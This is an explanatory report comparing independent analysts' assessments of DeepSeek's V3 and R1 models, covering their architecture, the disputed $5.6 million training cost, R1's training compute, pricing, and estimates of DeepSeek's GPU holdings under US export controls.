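# Independent technical assessments of DeepSeek V3 and R1

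## What did DeepSeek release, and what did independent analysts find new in it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) traces the company to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023. Two of its models drew worldwide attention. V3, a general-purpose chat model, came out on 26 December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of both models, so anyone with enough hardware could run them, but it did not release the training data.

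On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost half a trillion dollars in market value. Lyons (2025) writes in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* that a small table in the V3 paper played a key role in that fall. The table, published a month earlier, put the training cost at $5.576 million.

Much of the early technical analysis in English came from five assessors, who worked from different evidence. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reacted to V3 on X, drawing on the paper and a few quick tests of his own. Nathan Lambert, whose team at the research institute Ai2 builds open language models, used the paper and a week of daily use to write *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* for his newsletter, Interconnects. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, relied on DeepSeek's papers. The research group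 Epoch AI used the papers and V3's published configuration file, and checked DeepSeek's numbers by calculation. Dylan Patel and his co-authors at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, added the firm's own estimates of who owns which chips. SemiAnalysis sells the detail behind those estimates to subscribers, so most readers cannot check it.

### Terms and hardware

V3 and R1 start from the same base model, which DeepSeek trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers then train a base model further to make it useful. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers, and the training software adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 from V3's base, and it distilled some of the R1 series' reasoning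 into the chat version of V3.

Engineers measure a training run in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The amount of arithmetic done in each hour depends on utilisation, the share of the chip's peak rate that the run uses. Epoch AI estimated V3's utilisation at about 23%.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to neighbouring chips are slower. Epoch AI puts their speed at about 100 gigabytes per second when GPUs pool their results, compared with 225 for the H100. Thompson described the cut as one of "memory bandwidth", which normally means the speed between a chip and its own memory. Nvidia did not reduce that speed, according to an earlier SemiAnalysis article that Lambert quotes. The distinction matters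 because V3's design sends an unusual amount of data between chips.

### What each part of V3 saves

The analysts found V3's attention mechanism to be its most original part. When a language model generates a token, attention compares that token with all the earlier ones. The software stores a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token, each a list of numbers, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation and takes up GPU memory that could otherwise serve more users. Standard attention runs many "heads" in parallel, each with its own keys and values. At V3's dimensions (128 heads, 128 numbers in each key and value, two bytes per number), standard attention would need 65,536 bytes of cache per token in every layer of the network.

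Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, reduces the memory needed for keys and values. A trained matrix compresses each token's internal representation into 512 numbers. The software stores these plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position, and other matrices rebuild the keys and values for all the heads when the model needs them. The 576 stored numbers take up 1,152 bytes per layer, a 57-fold reduction according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). Over V3's 61 layers, the total is about 70 kilobytes per token.

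Most of V3's competitors had already replaced standard attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, makes the fairer comparison between V3 and two open-weight models that use grouped-query attention, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

| Model | KV cache per token | Training arithmetic per token |
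|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 250 billion operations |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 394 billion operations |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 2,448 billion operations |

Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that latent attention cuts the cache by about 93.3% "versus standard attention", a figure that circulated widely. It comes from DeepSeek's V2 paper, where the baseline was the company's previous model, a 67-billion-parameter network that already used grouped-query attention. Lee, in *DeepSeek*, attributes a reduction of roughly 80% against grouped-query attention to the new attention design, with other memory savings bringing the total to 93.3%. The figure therefore understates the saving against true standard attention, which is about 98%. It also overstates what the attention design alone saves against the rival models in the table above, which is 79% for Qwen and 86% for Llama.

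In exchange for this saving, the GPU has to do more arithmetic per token to use the compressed store. Epoch AI calculated that V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the network once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. In DeepSeek's V2 experiments, the compressed approach gave better quality than grouped-query attention, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. Operators also need software built for the compressed format. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports trouble with this requirement and could not demonstrate the benefit in its tests.

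The largest saving in training comes from the mixture-of-experts design, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, one shared expert processes every token and the router picks 8 more out of 256. Epoch AI checked the parameter count against the configuration file. There are 58 of these layers with 256 experts in each, and each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, which gives 653 billion parameters, nearly the whole model.

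Mixture of experts was an old idea, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly used it. Thompson credits DeepSeek with making the experts smaller and more specialised, with adding the shared ones, and with better routing. Routing is hard because a router left to itself tends to overload a few favourites. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, and too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers describe their alternative in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The router scores each expert for a given token, then adds a bias to the score before it picks the top eight. After every training step the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a fixed amount and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only the choice. How much each chosen expert contributes to the output still depends on the original score. (DeepSeek kept a very small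 penalty as well, against extreme imbalance within a single text, so its label "auxiliary-loss-free" is slightly generous.)

DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, and a single outlier can ruin the precision of every number that shares its scale. The engineers therefore gave a separate scale to each group of 128 values flowing through the network and to each 128-by-128 block of weights. They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. They kept sensitive parts, including attention, at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

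DeepSeek wrote that it had validated 8-bit training "for the first time" on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues countered that leading US labs had been doing this for some time. They offered no evidence, but both statements could be true if the US labs had not published their work. Lambert treated DeepSeek's work as a real engineering feat because it had to build by hand what Nvidia's next generation of chips would support directly. He put the practical gain at less than double, because only part of the model runs in 8 bits.

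Multi-token prediction is the technique that most clearly originated outside DeepSeek. DeepSeek and Lambert both credit earlier work from Meta. During training, an added module predicts one more token beyond the next, which provides more learning signal from the same text. DeepSeek changed the method to predict the extra tokens in sequence, with each prediction building on the one before. After training, operators can discard the module or speed up generation by using it to draft tokens ahead.

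V3 also relies on custom communication code, because its experts sit on different machines and nearly every token has to travel between them. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic went over the slower links between machines, delivering tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could take longer than the entire 55-day training run. DeepSeek's schedule, called DualPipe, overlaps the traffic with computation so that the chips do not sit idle. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four machines and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every GPU for moving data. Thompson argued that effort on that scale "only makes sense if you are using H800s".

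### How new, and how good?

Lambert thought it was debatable which of these parts contributed most. He noted sceptics' claim that supercomputing specialists had long done such optimisation, but answered that only three to five other AI labs had done it well. Overall, he judged that V3 showed "consistent gains accumulated on careful engineering and decision making". Epoch AI and Thompson likewise traced most of the ingredients to DeepSeek's earlier work in 2024. Patel and colleagues went further, crediting DeepSeek with innovations that leading labs had not yet achieved, and expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. Latent attention best fits that description, since they had said that leading labs had already achieved 8-bit training.

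Karpathy's post, most of which Willison reproduces in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, focused on efficiency. Karpathy wrote that Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours, while V3 looked stronger after 2.8 million, about 11 times less. He also called the budget "a joke", in a passage quoted in Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek-V3*. As the table above shows, Llama needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so V3's sparse design alone accounts for nearly all of the gap. The 8-bit arithmetic and the communication code mainly kept waiting time from reducing that advantage.

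He said V3 would be "highly impressive" if it also held up in user rankings and informal tests. It partly did. Lambert reported that V3 had reached the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. He found it very capable in his own use but thought its post-training was shallow, as if the model "has more to offer than it delivers", and he did not expect to keep using it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other people's tests in *DeepSeek v3*, with similar results. On one private set of 10,000 instruction-following prompts, V3 scored 51.7%, level with GPT-4o at 52% and well below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.9%. Users complained of repetitive output and endless loops. Mowshowitz concluded that V3 was plausibly as good as GPT-4o but not as good as Sonnet, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put it level with both. Patel and colleagues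 pointed out that GPT-4o was by then seven months old.

The same question came up when R1 was compared with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek had published both models' scores, and o1 led on 6 of them. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because labs tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. Patel and colleagues went further and wrote that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. That cannot be literally true, since DeepSeek published the 6 on which o1 led.

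They had a stronger case when they pointed to Google, which had released Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking a month before R1, at a lower price and with little fanfare. They judged Google's model to be as good as R1, but acknowledged that Google had published only three benchmark results. Chatbot Arena's voters placed it above R1, though Mowshowitz, who reported this in *deepseek panic at the app store*, took it as a sign that the ranking was bad.

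Analysts disagreed most sharply about efficiency. Thompson called DeepSeek "absolutely the leader in efficiency" but said it did not lead overall, because OpenAI had already shown a stronger model, o3. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek also trailed the leading US labs in software efficiency, by about six months. Patel and colleagues cite a fourfold fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability, and at that pace a lab six months behind needs twice as much compute for the same capability. Neither side could settle the disagreement, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published what resources they used to train their models. Thompson compared DeepSeek with what was publicly known, while Epoch AI judged the labs' unpublished efficiency from the quality of the finished models.

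Karpathy resisted the conclusion many investors drew in the week of the market fall. Sullivan (2025) quotes him in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption* as saying he would "never bet against compute" as the long-run limit on achievable intelligence, including the compute used for experiments. In his review of 2025, which Willison excerpts, Karpathy cited the R1 paper for examples of problem-solving strategies that models develop under reinforcement learning.

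These rankings date from the winter of 2024–25, and DeepSeek has since moved on to its V4 series. As of late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, are some months behind.

### The price gap

The most visible difference for customers was price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large margins and DeepSeek's very thin ones, and did not think R1 was inherently that much cheaper to run. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share.

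DeepSeek's own figures from March 2025 only partly fit this explanation. Freethink's *How DeepSeek rewrote the rules of the AI race* reports the company's calculation that charging R1 prices for all its traffic would bring in $562,027 a day, against $87,072 in GPU rental. The revenue is hypothetical, since DeepSeek gave away or discounted much of the service, and the costs leave out staff and research. Even so, a list price more than six times the hardware cost does not suggest a thin margin. If the figures are right, R1 was cheaper to serve than Epoch AI assumed. That makes it more likely that a more efficient model explains part of the price gap between R1 and o1, a possibility Epoch AI had declined to rule out. How much of the gap came from OpenAI's markup is unknown without OpenAI's cost of running o1.

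## Did DeepSeek V3 really cost $5.6 million to train?

The $5.6 million figure is probably right if "cost" means the market rent of the GPUs during the run that produced the model. The analysts who checked the arithmetic found the reported GPU hours plausible. But the figure excludes what DeepSeek spent on research before that run, which outsiders can only estimate.

### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

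In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the engineers list the hours for each stage and price them at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer contexts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

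Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the 2,048-GPU cluster. At that rate, the whole dataset took about 55 days. The full cluster could have finished post-training in two and a half hours.

The dollar column is GPU hours multiplied by a price, not a record of what DeepSeek paid. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that outsiders didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its GPUs, and The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* could not say whether $2 an hour was the going rate in China. The price looks reasonable, though. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, assumes that a GPU costs $10,000 a year in capital and perhaps another 50–100% to operate, or $1.70 to $2.30 an hour. Raising or lowering the hourly price by 50 cents would change the total by $1.4 million.

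DeepSeek was open about the limits of the figure. Right after giving the total, the engineers wrote that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component to see how much it contributes.)

### Whether the run could have been so short

Epoch AI checked the GPU hours using the rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that each GPU could do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At that rate, the cluster could have done about 14.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 55 days, so the run needed only 23% of the cluster's peak capacity.

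This calculation gave a rather low utilisation. If DeepSeek had badly understated its hours, the result would tend to be implausibly high. Epoch AI concluded that the mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive".

Training V3 required heavy traffic between GPUs because DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 of them. Each token has to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers, and each trip carries 7,168 numbers at two bytes apiece. A single token therefore causes about 6.7 megabytes of traffic just to reach its experts, and the full dataset causes about 10²⁰ bytes. DeepSeek's engineers say that without countermeasures, their GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

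The countermeasures hid much of this delay but used up computing capacity. DeepSeek reserved 20 processing units on each chip, or 15% of the total, for moving data. The layers are also split across 16 groups of GPUs that work in sequence, so some groups wait at the start and end of each training step. Zhao and colleagues measured this wait at about 2 seconds of every 20-second step. V3's small experts slow training further. Nvidia's engineers later tuned the same design and reported in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) that matrix multiplication, the work GPUs do fastest, took up about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for V3.

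Thompson made his own check in Stratechery with different inputs. He used 333.3 billion FLOP per token, 50% more than Epoch AI's rule gives, and a peak cluster speed of 3.97 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 30% higher than Epoch AI's. He did not state the result, but on those numbers training would take 14.4 days at full speed, so a 55-day run would mean 26% utilisation. He concluded that "the burden of proof is on the doubters".

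Nvidia sold the H800 both as a plug-in card and as a faster module called SXM. Epoch AI had assumed the card, but Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek later confirmed that the company used the module. Thompson's figure for the chip's peak speed was therefore about right, though their published measurements show that his figure for the arithmetic per token was too high.

| Source of the inputs | FLOP per token | Peak per GPU (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Utilisation over 55 days |
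|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 222 billion | 1,500 | 23% |
| Stratechery | 333 billion | 1,940 | 26% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 250 billion | 1,980 | 19% |

The run is feasible on any of these assumptions. At the measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, which also matches the original claim. Because both numbers come from DeepSeek, this shows that its figures are consistent but doesn't independently prove them.

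Whether 19% is poor depends on what it is measured against. It compares the run with the chip's 8-bit peak, which V3 could never have reached because DeepSeek kept attention and some other parts at higher precision. Against the 16-bit peak, Zhao and colleagues report 39–44%, depending on how one counts the arithmetic in attention. Willison gives 30.84 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which works out at roughly 330 trillion operations per second on each GPU. DeepSeek's GPUs averaged 385 trillion, slightly more than Meta's, on a design that is much harder to run. The inefficiency Epoch AI identified was that V3 fell short of the doubling in speed that 8-bit arithmetic offers in theory.

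Press's estimate of November 2025 confirms little more than the order of magnitude of DeepSeek's figure. Using general scaling formulas, he got 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and he called the agreement "remarkably good". He counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two, so their similar totals represent different amounts of computation. He also assumed that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, a length DeepSeek reached only in the short second stage. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the length Zhao and colleagues use for their count, his formula gives about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 3.4 million if his assumed GPU speed counts multiplications and additions separately, as chip makers do. DeepSeek's 2.66 million lies between the two.

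The Next Platform expressed the most open doubt, in an article published on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Its writer accepted that DeepSeek's optimisations would help, but was "very skeptical" that they added up to a tenfold saving in hardware, and found the small cluster "hard to accept until someone else repeats the task". The cluster's size had also surprised Karpathy, who thought a model this capable was supposed to need closer to 16,000 GPUs. Neither had applied the arithmetic above to the sparse design.

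Nvidia's engineers have since tested the part of the claim that was in doubt, the training speed. On 1,024 H100s, they ran V3's design at 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. However, they measured speed without training a model to the end, forced the router to spread tokens evenly, and used DeepSeek's own open-source communication library on chips with faster links than the H800's. Still, Nvidia has every reason to make its chips look fast, and its result was slightly slower than DeepSeek's, so other skilled engineers can achieve DeepSeek's GPU-hours, but not easily.

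### What the figure leaves out

The other dispute was about what "cost" should mean. Lambert accepted the GPU-hours and called them a useful measure of efficiency, but he thought it "deceptive" to treat the market price of the final run as the cost of the model. Labs usually test ideas in thousands of small runs before they risk a large one, and he estimated that such experiments for V3 used 2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11–22 million. He based this estimate on common practice, not on DeepSeek's records. For example, he wrote that his own team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release, Tülu 3, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

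The table also leaves out the cost of staff and of other models that went into V3, such as the early reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used as training data. The V3 paper has 139 technical authors. Lambert put the cost of running the company for a year at about $500 million, with wide error bars because he did not know what business costs in China. On that estimate, the final run was about 1% of a year's spending. Most of the $500 million is computing hardware, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many GPUs DeepSeek had.

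Patel and colleagues made the same objection more bluntly in SemiAnalysis. They called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They wrote that latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and they estimated the cost of its servers at $1.6 billion. They slightly overstated their case by listing the cost of owning the hardware among the missing items, because a market rent normally covers the owner's purchase, power and hosting for the hours used. It doesn't cover the rest of the fleet, or the hours when the same GPUs did other work.

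None of this contradicts Epoch AI, which asked whether one run could have used the hours DeepSeek reported. Lambert and Patel asked what a company must spend before it can do such a run. Each side also accepted the other's point. Epoch AI noted that its numbers ignored experiments and staff, and Thompson wrote that nobody could replicate "DeepSeek the company" for $5.576 million. Lambert later added a note to his article clarifying that he was criticizing the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself.

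A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. At the same $2 an hour, Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million, and Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions. On these figures, V3 was several times cheaper than either. Investors were alarmed by a misleading comparison of the cost of V3's final run with the $10 billion or so that each of the largest American companies was spending on AI in a year.

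Lambert expected that within a few years, once tools and know-how had spread, a lab really could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. Faster chips have brought that closer. At the speed *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports for Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, V3's pretraining would drop to about 870,000 GPU-hours, though each hour costs more.

### What R1 added

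DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025, so Epoch AI estimated one. The cost of reinforcement learning grows with the number and length of the answers the model generates. Epoch AI estimated this cost for R1-Zero, the model DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. It used charts in the R1 paper to estimate about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, and flagged this as its biggest uncertainty.

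Those inputs imply 524 million answers and about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI counted eight operations per active parameter for each token, four to generate it (twice the usual number, because of latent attention) and four to learn from it. The total was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, or about $1 million if the GPUs were used as efficiently as in pretraining. Later stages might have doubled the cost, but the borrowed batch size might have been too large, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's training.

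DeepSeek published its own numbers in September 2025, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

This is in addition to the cost of V3, and it is similarly incomplete. DeepSeek's researchers first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 GPUs, and the table does not list that work.

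Epoch AI's estimate was thus more than three times too high, but its main conclusion held: R1's extra training cost about 5% as much as V3's pretraining. It came that close because two much larger errors nearly cancelled. The disclosed settings for R1-Zero are 10,400 steps with 32 questions each and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step. That makes 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of what Epoch AI assumed. (The paper also describes the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which does not fit the roughly 80,000 reasoning questions it lists. Taking that description literally would make the number of answers smaller still.)

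With so few answers, the GPUs must have been far less busy than Epoch AI thought possible. DeepSeek did not publish the run's utilisation, but it can be estimated from the length of the answers. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, its formula gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over 101,000 GPU-hours, that is about 1.2% of the peak rate Epoch AI used. The true average was probably longer, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in the run. But even counting the extra attention computation for long answers, the average would have to be nearly 12,000 tokens for utilisation to reach 5%, a level Epoch AI had called unrealistic.

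The likely reason is that GPUs had to wait for the longest answer in each round. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, only 16 per GPU, and a round could not finish until every answer was complete. An answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI took from DeepSeek's public service. The run had about 650 rounds in 198 hours, or 18 minutes per round including the training itself. Epoch AI had estimated this kind of delay at 7 to 8 days in total, close to the actual 198 hours, but it wrongly assumed that a cluster four times as large would be busy all that time.

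Patel and colleagues noticed that the original R1 paper did not mention compute, and inferred that DeepSeek had left the number out because it would show that the company had more GPUs than it had publicly claimed. If the September figures are right, R1 did not need more GPUs than DeepSeek had already disclosed. It used 512 at a time, a quarter of the cluster described for V3, and that full cluster could have supplied all 147,000 GPU-hours in three days. Patel and colleagues had also expected creating the training data to need a significant amount of compute, but it took 3% of the total.

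The figures come only from DeepSeek, so concealment remains possible. But a company trying to understate its compute would have little reason to publish settings that imply its GPUs were so idle. The inference about R1 was most likely wrong, though DeepSeek may still have had many more GPUs, as Patel and colleagues believed. It used A100s for the early experiments, so it had at least some GPUs beyond the V3 cluster.

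## How many GPUs did DeepSeek have, and how is that known?

DeepSeek has never published how many GPUs it has. The best-known estimate, from SemiAnalysis, is about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. Disclosures by DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, account for a few thousand H800s and about 10,000 older A100s. The rest of the estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check it.

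### The SemiAnalysis estimate

On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They said it also had orders for "many more" H20s, the version of the chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, from the generation before Hopper, in 2021. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

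The H800s and H100s add up to only 20,000. The other 30,000 are presumably H20s, and *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them that way. But Patel and colleagues don't say how many H20s DeepSeek had. They write that it had orders for more and that it already served its models more efficiently on the chip, so some had evidently arrived. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more cautiously credited Patel with an estimate of "at least 20,000" Hoppers, half H100s and half H800s.

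Access to GPUs also doesn't imply ownership. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek shares the GPUs with High-Flyer, that the GPUs are in several locations, and that the two companies use them for trading as well as AI. They did not say how many of them DeepSeek could use at any one time.

CSIS describes the estimate's sources as anonymous people in the industry, and the detailed model is behind a paywall. The $1.6 billion server cost does not provide a separate check on the chip count, because SemiAnalysis probably multiplied that count by prices, and any error in it would carry over to the cost. Spread over 60,000 chips, including the A100s, the cost comes to about $27,000 each, close to the $30,000 that Lambert gives in Interconnects as the market price of one H100. The cost figure also seems to have changed early on, since Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train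 DeepSeek* reported it as $1.3 billion.

The one hint from DeepSeek itself is in its job advertisements, where Patel and colleagues say it boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no usage limits. Recruiters have reason to exaggerate, but High-Flyer's A100s alone would account for part of that number.

### How the number changed as people repeated it

The figure of 50,000 dates from November 2024, when Patel posted on X that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs", as quoted in Stratechery. In early January, Lambert gave a range of 20,000 to 50,000, taking the lower figure from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the higher one from Patel. He described both as "A100 equivalent", which was probably a slip for the higher figure, because Patel had counted Hoppers.

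The figure of 50,000 GPUs became famous on 23 January 2025, when Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the training-data company Scale AI, spoke to CNBC in Davos. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025) reported his general claim that China had more H100s than people thought. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes his more specific "understanding" that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s" but could not discuss them because of US export controls. Thompson guessed that Wang had Patel's post in mind. A week later, Patel and colleagues warned that 50,000 Hoppers were not the same as 50,000 H100s.

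The figure grew again in April 2025, when the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party for the US Congress, credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips". The committee had added the 10,000 A100s to reach that number. Its press release then said DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". The press release turned an estimate of how many chips DeepSeek and a hedge fund could use between them into a claim about how many it took to build the models.

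These numbers are hard to compare because the chips differ greatly in speed. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 or H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for an A100 and 148 trillion for an H20. The table converts each claim into the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed.

| Source | What the figure counts | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
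| Interconnects | 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents | 6,300 to 15,800 |
| CSET | 20,000 H100s and H800s | 20,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 50,000 Hoppers, if 30,000 are H20s | 24,500 |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | The same Hoppers plus 10,000 A100s | 27,600 |
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |

Wang's version therefore implies about twice as much computing power as the estimate it probably came from. The conversion somewhat undervalues the H20, which has more and faster memory than the H100. That advantage matters more for answering users than for training.

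### Which chips Nvidia could sell to China

The difference between Hoppers and H100s also matters legally. On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. CSIS says this ended sales of the A100 and meant that Nvidia could never lawfully sell the H100 there. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which complied with the rules because their links were slower, though their processing power was not reduced. Officials had expected such a redesign to take years. They extended the restrictions to these chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then developed the H20, which has fast links but much less processing power.

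The H20 remained legal until 15 April 2025, when the Commerce Department banned its sale to China, according to the think tank FDD (2025). That summer Nvidia said it had received assurances that it would get licences to resume sales, according to Wccftech. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a faster version of the H100, but shipments had not begun by February 2026. The newer Blackwell chips remained banned, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

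DeepSeek and High-Flyer could thus have bought most of the fleet that SemiAnalysis described, except for the 10,000 H100s, without anyone breaking US law. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Patel dates the purchase of the V3 cluster's H800s to late 2023, around the time the chip became illegal to export, but he does not suggest that the purchase was unlawful.

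### Does V3's design show that DeepSeek had only H800s?

Thompson inferred from V3's design that DeepSeek had probably built it with legal chips. He noted in Stratechery that DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Nvidia's usual programming platform, CUDA, doesn't allow this, he wrote, so the engineers had to use PTX, a language much closer to the hardware. He reasoned that a team with H100s would have found it easier to use a larger cluster and do far less optimisation. In his view, all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800".

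The constraint was the H800's slower links between chips. Thompson mistakenly called it memory bandwidth, but his reasoning was about traffic between chips, so the error doesn't affect his argument. According to The Next Platform, only the plug-in version of the H800, which DeepSeek did not use, also has slower memory.

But "all" is too strong, because much of V3's traffic runs between servers, over separate network equipment that is no faster for H100s. A team with H100s would have faced much of the same problem. Nvidia's engineers later used DeepSeek's communication library when they ran V3's design on H100s. Latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is serving users, which is useful on any chip.

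Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to the cluster that trained V3. A company with 10,000 H100s elsewhere would still have to design the model for the chips used to train it. CSIS similarly concluded that the design strongly suggests that DeepSeek uses many H800s and that H800s alone are enough to train such a model, but doesn't rule out other chips. CSIS also noted that DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. Its silence about other chips is therefore weak evidence either way.

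### How a large fleet fits with a 2,048-GPU run

A training run needs GPUs in one place with fast connections between them. Lambert thought the 2,048 H800s were probably DeepSeek's best cluster for pretraining, and that its other GPUs were either elsewhere or lacked the necessary networking equipment. He wrote that DeepSeek would happily have used more at once if it could, because a run of several months ties up a lab's most valuable asset.

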